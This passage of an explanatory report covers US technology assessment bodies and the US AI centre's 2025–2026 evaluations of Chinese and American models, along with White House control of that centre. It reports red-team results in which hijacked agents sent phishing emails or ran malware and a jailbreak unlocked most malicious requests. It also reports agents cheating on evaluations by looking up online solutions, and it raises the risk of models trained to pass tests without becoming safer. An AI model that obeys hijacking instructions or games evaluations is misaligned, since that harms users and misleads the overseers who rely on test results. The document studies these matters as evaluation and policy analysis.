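Chance affected when OTA closed, since it would probably have survived 1995 without the 1994 election. But Democrats later controlled both chambers and did not bring it back, so bad luck in one year can't explain its long absence.

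AI evaluation bodies resemble OTA more closely than CBO as long as nobody has to wait for their reports before acting. Some bills would give the US centre a fixed role, but people learn to work around a measurement once it is required. A bill's sponsors can delay its most expensive parts until after the years that CBO counts, and AI developers could train a model to pass a required test without making it safer.

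### What Congress built in place of OTA

The General Accounting Office, renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, has gradually taken over some of OTA's work. Congress paid for a trial assessment of biometric border controls in 2002. In 2019, GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, about as many as OTA completed in a single year in the 1980s. Packard's claim that other agencies could easily take over the work therefore looks doubtful, although Congress also seems to have managed with much less of it.

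GAO's methods resemble OTA's in some ways. EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology offices, reports in its *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* that GAO uses expert groups assembled by the National Academies and has people inside and outside the agency review its work. Federal agencies that supplied information can also review drafts. After the missile defence dispute, Warner had recommended that OTA collect agencies' comments in this way.

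As of 2020, the team had no specific statutory authority for technology assessments and relied on instructions that accompany Congress's annual budget. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) argued that the team would grow only if committees came to depend on it. Being part of a large audit agency makes the team harder to abolish than OTA was, but also exposes it to disputes unrelated to technology.

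On 16 November 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to lead the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for 15 years. GAO had found that the Trump administration repeatedly broke the law by withholding money that Congress had approved, and its head, the comptroller general, can sue over such cases. Democrats called the nomination an attempt to escape oversight. Rosenberg (2026), in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*, noted that Ueland was also a budget expert and longtime Senate aide.

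The previous search for a comptroller general took more than a year. This time members had 24 hours to find candidates, according to Heckman (2026) in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*. Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* that Ueland's confirmation was in doubt by 24 November. By then, the Senate's Democratic leader was promising a bipartisan search once his party took control. The next comptroller general will also lead the technology team.

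## The US centre's evaluations of DeepSeek, 2025 and 2026

OTA could publish a paper against the president's missile shield because it worked for Congress. The US centre works for the Commerce Secretary, and the White House ordered its evaluations of Chinese AI models. In September 2025 and May 2026, its staff compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. They found the best American models more capable both times. In 2025 they reported that a comparable American model was cheaper to use, but in 2026 they found DeepSeek's cheaper on most tests.

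### What the White House ordered

DeepSeek startled the AI industry in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that performed well despite low training costs. That July, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models on a single subject, "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The centre was to publish the results "as appropriate", which allowed it to keep them private.

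The centre's staff tested much more than that. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's press release for their first report, described the order more broadly, as a direction to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and cited the centre's duty to compare American and adversary systems. This wider reading let the staff carry out a fairly conventional technical comparison, with the political question as one part. It also suited Lutnick, because he could talk about who was winning as well as about propaganda.

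### The findings of September 2025

The staff tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Some were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies. Staff ran DeepSeek's models on machines they controlled and sent nothing to the company's servers, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

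The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in programming and hacking. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 scored 40%. General knowledge scores were much closer, at about 90% for GPT-5 and 89% for V3.1 on one test. GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 overall and cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks.

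The security results were more lopsided. In simulated hijacking attacks, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey the attacker as agents built on the American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. In one set of tests, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model wrote none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

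Staff also tried jailbreaking, which is wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A difference that large is unlikely to come from an unlucky choice of questions.

Staff ran the test the White House had asked for by putting 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations to the models. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The underlying rates were low, and Ticong gave them as 5% of V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for American models. This measure depends more on judgement than the others, since someone has to decide which statements count as misleading narratives.

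### What Lutnick made of them

NIST quoted Lutnick near the top of its press release. "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said, adding that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The staff had been more careful than Lutnick. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted their disclaimers alongside his words. The staff wrote that including a model in the report did not assert its "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and that their measurements had known methodological limitations. The first disclaimer is hard to take literally, because they had just measured which models did better on specific tasks. It may partly reflect an old caution at the agency, whose predecessor refused to name the battery powder it had tested.

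"Trailing far behind" fairly describes DeepSeek's hacking scores, but not its general knowledge scores. Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI went further beyond the evidence, because tests of three models from one Chinese company can't show that a French or Korean model is dangerous. A minister may decide that his country should not depend on foreign technology, but Lutnick told the public that the staff's report had shown this.

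Members of Congress also used the report. Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). This was a more ordinary use of expert evidence, since being easy to hijack is a good reason to keep a model off an official's laptop, whoever made it.

### Hartford's objections

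Eric Hartford called the report a "political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford builds uncensored open-weight models, as he says in the essay, so he has an interest in how people see such models. His objections still need answers, and some are partly right.

He complained that the centre had used "secret benchmarks" that nobody could reproduce. Much of the evaluation was public. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) listed seven public benchmarks in programming, knowledge and mathematics. It also noted that the hijacking tests used AgentDojo, a public testing framework. CAISI has published its improvements to that code. Anyone with enough computing power can run these tests on DeepSeek's models. The objection is stronger against the narrative test, which the staff built because no standard one existed.

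Private benchmarks also have a good purpose. Once tasks and answers are online, a developer may train a model on them, even by accident, and a high score may then reflect memorised answers. Agents with internet access can also look up the answers during a test. Hamin and Edelman discussed this kind of problem in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on the centre's blog. The centre found three instances of GPT-5 solving a Cybench task with an online solution, and none involving R1 or R1-0528. It had no political reason to publish this about an American model. Even if all three instances had counted as full successes in the DeepSeek comparison, removing them would have cut GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 points, far less than its lead of about 34.

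Secrecy also keeps critics from checking a test, but the centre could publish its private tasks once it stops using them.

Hartford accused NIST of suggesting spying by blurring together three ways of using DeepSeek. A customer can use DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, run the downloaded model on a private computer, or rent it from another company that hosts it. He also pointed out that the report contained no evidence of hidden surveillance code. That was true, but the main security findings didn't depend on such code. An agent running on a private computer can still follow instructions in a malicious email and send out someone's passwords if it has access to them. Watching the network while a model answers simple questions, as Hartford suggested, would not reveal this weakness.

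The distinction may matter more for censorship. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested R1 with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers differed from those of the comparison models in all ten categories, but a version hosted on Amazon's cloud did not show the same difference. A customer's choice of host may therefore affect how often political messages appear, and a single rate for "DeepSeek" would not reflect this.

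The seven models included another open model, gpt-oss, although Hartford also wrote that the centre "didn't compare to other open models" and asked where Llama and Mistral were. He himself called gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". The centre's staff found that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek's models, unlike gpt-oss, helped with most malicious requests when given a well-known jailbreak. Openness alone therefore doesn't explain DeepSeek's poor results.

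One American open-weight model is a small sample, however, and the headline figure of 12 times came from a comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4, which customers can use only through services where the developer may add filters and monitoring. The American models also came from only two companies. MeriTalk noticed that the centre had left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that had produced misinformation and hateful language.

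Hartford wrote that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token (no methodology provided)". Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. The centre had compared the total cost of doing the same tasks, which depends on how many tokens and attempts a model needs as well as the price per token. According to Daily Security Review, the staff explained why they had paired V3.1 with a smaller American model and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. Hartford could have objected to their choice of model, but was wrong to say they had given no method.

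His best point may be that the centre "didn't test U.S. models for U.S. bias". It asked American models the questions about China, but it had no matching set about the United States. The *AI Action Plan* recognised that American models could be biased, since it told the government to buy only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias", but it asked the centre to look for Communist Party messages only in Chinese models. The choice of comparison models also affects the result. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* warned that its comparison models were mostly Western and that Asian ones could have given a different answer. A matching set of questions about the United States would have made the result on China more convincing to readers in other countries.

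Hartford took Lutnick's statement as proof that the report was "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation". An evaluation ordered for a political reason can still be accurate, and most of Hartford's technical objections don't invalidate the measurements. But Lutnick's statement made it easier for critics to dismiss the whole report without finding a mistake in it.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

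The centre's next report on a Chinese model had a less triumphant tone. It covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 93% on one mathematics contest, slightly more than GPT-5, and 40% on Cybench, the same as V3.1.

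The staff kept the test of party narratives and made it more informative by expanding the questions, testing in four languages and reporting an "alignment score", the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agreed with when asked about a subject. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. A company serving Spanish-speaking customers would learn more from these figures than from a general warning about Chinese models.

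CAISI warned readers not to compare the new scores directly with those from September, because the questions had changed. The warning was good practice, but the change meant that no one could use the two reports to see whether Chinese models were becoming more or less censored.

The centre also reported that few people had adopted Kimi. Its first-month downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, were a tenth of R1's in its first month. An office trying to alarm the public about Chinese AI would have had little reason to report this.

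### One scale for every model

In May 2026 the centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. This time staff combined each model's benchmark results into a single score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Students' percentages aren't comparable if some take an easy exam and others a hard one, so the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treated 35 AI models as the students and the tasks in 16 benchmarks as the questions.

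In the version the centre chose, a model's chance of solving a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding.

Two models are easier to compare using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this formula, the odds are e raised to the power θ − δ. If two models attempt the same task, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels out the task's difficulty, so the ratio depends only on the difference in their abilities.

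The centre set the ability scale so that every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's (3 to the power 460/200). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. Taking both margins at their extremes gives a ratio between about 9 and 17.

Odds 12.5 times as high don't mean that GPT-5.5 solves 12.5 times as many tasks:

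| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The advantage is large on tasks that are hard for V4 Pro and almost disappears on those that are easy for it. Benchmarks include both kinds, so the ratio for a whole benchmark is usually smaller. On a hacking benchmark called CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks and V4 Pro an estimated 32%, so GPT-5.5's overall odds of solving a task were about five times as high. The centre tested V4 Pro on only some of those tasks and used the statistical model to estimate the rest.

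A single score also assumes that one kind of ability explains success in every subject. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A mathematician choosing between them would learn little from the 460 points. The score also depends on how much each subject counts. The centre gave its five subject areas equal weight. Three of the nine benchmarks it listed were mathematics contests and only one, ARC-AGI-2, tested abstract reasoning, so that benchmark could count for as much as all three contests.

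### How far behind was DeepSeek?

Staff expressed the gap in months by plotting each model's score against its release date and fitting separate trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and the American line was generally about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro had matched American models that were only two months old.

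DeepSeek and CAISI reported results on different benchmarks, each of its own choosing, so either could have picked tests that suited it. CAISI said it had "pre-committed" to its benchmarks rather than selecting them after seeing the results. Pre-commitment prevents a tester from, for example, running 20 benchmarks and publishing only the nine with the largest American lead, which would produce a misleading average even if every published score were correct.

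The protection is weaker if outsiders can't confirm when the tester chose the benchmarks, and the evaluation included no dated list of them. The staff had used five of the nine benchmarks in 2025, so critics had some record to check. But GPT-5.5's three largest leads were on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which were all new to the centre's DeepSeek reports. An innocent explanation is that leading models already scored above 90% on most of the older tests, so those tests could no longer separate them. If the centre had published its list before DeepSeek released the model, critics would have had much less reason to question the choice.

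Of the three benchmarks with the largest gaps, only PortBench was private to the centre. The ARC Prize Foundation, a private organisation, built ARC-AGI-2 and kept the questions used here out of public view. The centre later described its hacking benchmark as public.

Staff also took steps to avoid handicapping the Chinese model. They used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced its reported score on a science test to check that they had set up the model correctly. For the mathematics tests in a July report on another Chinese model, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), they used a prompt supplied by the developer. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores would have been 5 to 10% lower.

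UK AISI reached similar conclusions about hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it on short tasks, but did worse on a long simulated attack than one released seven months before it. AISI and the US centre both compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The two bodies work together, so their agreement isn't fully independent, but they serve different governments and used different sets of tasks.

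The gap also seemed to be closing. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability to be similar to that of an American model released six months earlier. By October, the testing company Artificial Analysis had placed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only three points behind the best American model on its index, according to 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. A different index can give a different gap, so this doesn't disprove the May estimate of an eight-month gap, but it is a good reason not to treat that estimate as permanent.

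### An unwelcome result on cost

For the cost comparison in May, the centre excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Its overall score was 749, close to V4 Pro's 800. Staff then measured what each model cost on the tasks both had solved.

V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The staff left out two benchmarks, one because their method couldn't yet handle its scoring and the other because of technical problems with the American model's run.

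The price comparison depends heavily on the choice of competitor. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had similar ability on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The US centre had chosen a competitor that was much harder to beat on price, and DeepSeek's model was still cheaper on most of the benchmarks.

In 2025, the centre found that a small OpenAI model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best. In 2026, it again compared DeepSeek with a small OpenAI model of similar ability, and the result favoured DeepSeek. That makes it less likely that the staff designed the comparison to guarantee an American win.

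The result is also more believable because it was awkward for the administration. Low cost was one of the main reasons for DeepSeek's fame, so a finding about price was hardly a small embarrassment that the centre might publish to make its larger claims more believable.

In its July report, CAISI also said that none of the publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The model withstood more of the centre's own attacks than other open-weight models had, though fewer than closed American models. So a Chinese model did well on the test that had produced the most alarming figure about DeepSeek in 2025, which makes Lutnick's general warning about foreign AI look weaker. CAISI also reported faults in GLM-5.2, including that it helped to write working cyberattacks and answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.

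### How the two DeepSeek reports differed

| Stage | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Capability, cost, security, party narratives and adoption | Capability and cost |
| Choosing the method | 19 public and private benchmarks | Nine main capability benchmarks, chosen in advance by the centre's account |
| Reaching the finding | American models ahead on nearly everything, including cost | American models about eight months ahead, but DeepSeek mostly cheaper |
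| Releasing it | Press release with a statement by Lutnick | Technical summary without a minister's statement |
| Using it | Lutnick warned against foreign AI, and LaHood sought a ban on government devices | No policy conclusion in the publication |

The methods and the release had improved by May. Readers could see how the staff had calculated the overall scores and chosen the competitor for the price comparison, and the release no longer mixed the results with a minister's boast. The narrower choice of questions is harder to judge. The 2025 press release had stressed hijacking and jailbreaking, but the May 2026 summary had no results on either, so a hospital or bank considering V4 Pro couldn't learn from it whether DeepSeek had fixed those weaknesses.

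The July evaluation of GLM-5.2 included security tests again, but not the test of party narratives. The joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) covered only hacking. Party narratives were the one subject the White House had named when it ordered evaluations of Chinese models, and the test for them had disappeared from these reports within a year.

Chinese models were probably still giving political answers. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports an undated experiment in which models answered questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in countries other than China. Kimi switched to Communist Party messages in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

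The staff may have dropped the test because it was hard to defend. It relied on contested judgements about which narratives were misleading, and Hartford had a good point about the lack of an American equivalent. Or they may have run short of time, since they tested V4 Pro in April and published the evaluation on 1 May. Either would be an ordinary professional reason. Alternatively, the centre may have run the test and kept the results private, as the order allowed, perhaps because a newer model had done better than officials expected.

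Neither the V4 Pro summary nor the GLM-5.2 report explains the omission, so outsiders can't tell whether the centre stopped testing or only stopped publishing the results.

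## How the White House took closer control of the US centre in 2026

Between April and October 2026, the US centre went through two directors, cut back its public reports on AI models and gained two White House officials as co-managers. In June the government restricted some of the most capable American models, and the centre played only a small part in those decisions. Much of what is known comes from anonymous officials, whose accounts conflict on several points.

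### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Within days Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, had the job instead. Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work and on who dropped him.

Mitchell (2026) reported the Commerce Department's account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the conservative news site the Daily Signal. In that account, Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department selected Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in "a different direction". But according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the White House removed Burns four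 days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

This was an ordinary appointment, handled clumsily, if Commerce changed its mind about its own recruit, but if the White House overruled Commerce, it was choosing the head of a small office inside NIST, a post well below those that usually interest a president. The suggested motive is plausible, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". However, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the time. There was also a good reason to hesitate over Burns, which the department's statement did not mention, because he would have been testing the models of a company he had just left and those of its rivals.

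Fall resigned in July after three months. Commerce confirmed this to Axios and named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head of the centre. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, but the department's April announcement, as Mitchell quoted it, had called him simply the "next Director". Axios reported only a resignation, though some critics later wrote that the White House had ousted Fall too.

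Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had taken over NIST only on 30 June. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News carried an Associated Press (AP) report on the centre. None of the centre's leaders in 2026 had the long tenure that was associated with higher scores in Lewis's study of federal programmes.

### Executive Order 14409

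On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave the lead in testing how well AI models can hack to the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), rather than to the US centre (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Trump gave them 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it.

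The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to count as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get it early. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

Commerce has only a consulting role in this work, through NIST's director. The order doesn't mention the centre or forbid anyone to publish an evaluation. It also covers only hacking ability, so it would not by itself explain silence about biological weapons or political bias.

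### The instruction to stop publishing

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal a week later that administration officials had instructed the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House. The centre would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies.

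A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". Her reply neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The instruction's wording is not public, so outsiders don't know which reports it covered or when it was due to end.

The halt was a sharp change from 5 May, when the centre announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) took the agreements as a sign that the administration was becoming more concerned about safety. Later that month, Commerce removed a section about the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. Some officials told the Journal that the June order assigned a new group to do work the centre was already doing.

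### Forty evaluations, mostly out of sight

After the Journal's story, critics often said that the centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) wrongly called them a "public track record" that gave everyone a shared baseline.

In its May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST wrote that the centre had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on advanced models that developers had not yet released. NIST did not claim to have published the evaluations. Developers often supplied these models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Most readers would have known little about this work even if the White House had never intervened.

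Until then, the centre's major public reports, on DeepSeek and Kimi, had been about Chinese models. So the halt probably deprived the public of fewer reports than the figure of 40 suggests. It may also have prevented reports that the centre would have published later, but outsiders cannot count those.

### What still came out

The centre then published two more model assessments. On 17 July it released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026). On 23 July it and UK AISI released a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which they updated on 12 August.

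Both assessments were of Chinese models, but the GLM-5.2 report, published five weeks after the reported halt, also contained results for American ones. In an appendix, CAISI gave scores on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had thought too dangerous for general release, scored 57%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. Staff had tested the American models with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do.

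The instruction may have covered only reports devoted to American models, or officials may have cleared the Chinese ones as exceptions because the AI Action Plan had called for them. The pause may also have been looser in practice than the Journal's sources believed. The first two explanations fit the pattern best. They would also worry a foreign reader more, because they would mean that the developer's nationality decides whether the public sees a report.

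The centre was still involved in published research in late 2026, so AP's statement in November that it had stopped publishing its research was too broad. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much a model adds to what people can do without it. "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI.

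Documents about methods help other testers, but a hospital can't learn from them which model failed. In late November the centre's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed the July report on GLM-5.2 as news. Readers could infer little from the centre's silence about American models released since that report.

### Two co-managers in the White House

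The centre is still formally part of NIST, but its actual reporting line is harder to establish.

On 12 October Reuters reported, citing the technology news site The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. An unnamed White House official described the plan, and an unnamed Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre six months before, which would have been around April. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment.

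AP reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

The two stories agree on the direction of the change but not on its form. One describes a transfer of three people, and the other an informal request to the staff who remained. Neither outlet cited a written order. A letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, gives some weak support to the claim about co-management. When he objected to the publication halt in June, he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, which suggests he saw the first two as the people to ask.

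If Lutnick invited the two men in April, he gave up some control before the halt, and Cairncross was not an outsider when he told the centre to stop publishing. The centre's staff may now have to satisfy Raman, Lutnick, Cairncross, Kratsios and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump put in charge of coordinating AI policy in October. Bimber thought that serving many principals had pushed OTA towards neutrality. That is unlikely to happen here, because OTA's principals belonged to rival parties, while these five all work for one president.

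### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On Friday 12 June, ten days after the executive order, Commerce told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. The government cited an undisclosed national security concern, which was later described as a narrow jailbreak. Five Democratic senators set out this sequence of events in a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

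Anthropic and Commerce negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

The centre's staff could help with this kind of question because they know how to test whether a jailbreak works reliably, how much dangerous help it unlocks, and whether the same request would succeed on models already on sale. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and someone had reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. But Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little effect, and that the outcome depended on a struggle among people with influence over the president. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent,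 White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, who had previously led the president's AI policy.

Politico, as summarised by Transformer, named seven officials who took part in the White House's early discussions of Mythos. None worked at the centre, though two, Lutnick and Cairncross, were supposedly in charge of it. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

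This evidence is secondhand, and a test result can influence a decision even if the person who produced it takes no part in the discussions. But if officials had wanted to rely on the centre, they would presumably have spoken to its director before a worldwide shutdown, not only after it.

### Politicization or centralization?

The removal of Burns is the only event of 2026 that looks like politicization. If the White House rejected him because of his former employer, it used a political test, though to exclude someone rather than to appoint a supporter. Fall had run a large federal science office and Raman an engineering school, so neither much resembles the campaign staff whose programmes did worst in Gallo and Lewis's study. Among the technical staff, Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July.

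The publication halt and the new reporting line are examples of centralization, because they gave White House officials decisions that NIST or Commerce could have made. The executive order is a mixed case, because it gave White House officials a consulting role but moved responsibility for classified hacking tests mainly to the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, which are outside the White House.

Centralization can leave a skilled staff in place but change what happens to their work. Cairncross and Kratsios can influence which models the centre tests and what it publishes without changing any results. None of these reports describes an official altering a finding. Critics fear that this could happen, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice under the present arrangement.

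### The argument for closer control

The administration's best argument is that some of these findings are dangerous. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could teach criminals to do the same, and the Journal reported that officials were worried about such misuse of Mythos and similar models. Even a score alone is of some use to an attacker, because it shows which model is most worth stealing or jailbreaking. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the June order as a way to strengthen cyber defences while keeping the American lead in AI.

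This justifies withholding attack methods and perhaps some scores, but not everything. The GLM-5.2 report gave scores for four leading models without explaining how to attack anything. The argument also applies poorly to tests of political bias, and hardly at all to the price of a model.

The White House official who described the October plan gave a more practical reason, saying that coordination with Commerce had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. The June episode lends this some support. If Commerce restricts a model on a Friday and the head of the testing office meets its developer on the Monday, the office's advice comes after the decision it should inform. Moe's account of presidential incentives would also have predicted the change.

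But the problems the same official described remained six months after Lutnick had reportedly invited the White House to co-manage the centre, so either co-management had not worked or there had been little of it.

Supporters of the move told AP that closeness to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. That hope is reasonable, since Bednar and Lewis found that agencies important to the president's agenda tend to receive more investment. AP gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, and Transformer put its funds for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Kratsios, one of the co-managers, has told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, suggested that it needs close to $100 million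 a year.

### Objections from both parties

In his letter of 26 June, Budd, a supporter of the administration, agreed with the order's aims and praised the NSA's expertise (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His complaint was about publication. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre had shown American businesses, "in a public fashion", how Chinese models compared with American ones and where DeepSeek's were insecure. He asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible".

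This argument rests on responsiveness as much as on neutrality, because if the president wants customers to choose American AI, he needs to offer them evidence they can read.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. His letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), asked why Burns and Fall had gone, why the agreements had disappeared from the website and why the centre had been unable to publish its assessments. He overstated the last point, since his own letter cited the assessment of Kimi K3. His complaint that the centre no longer reported on Chinese propaganda and censorship was stronger. Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for that test.

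The five Democratic senators were more concerned with the decisions on Anthropic and OpenAI. They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but argued that customers who can't predict when an American model will become unavailable may turn to Chinese ones, which would defeat the administration's purpose. They wrote to six officials and asked what each was responsible for and what role the centre had. They also asked how the government would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk, and whether a company could submit technical evidence in its defence.

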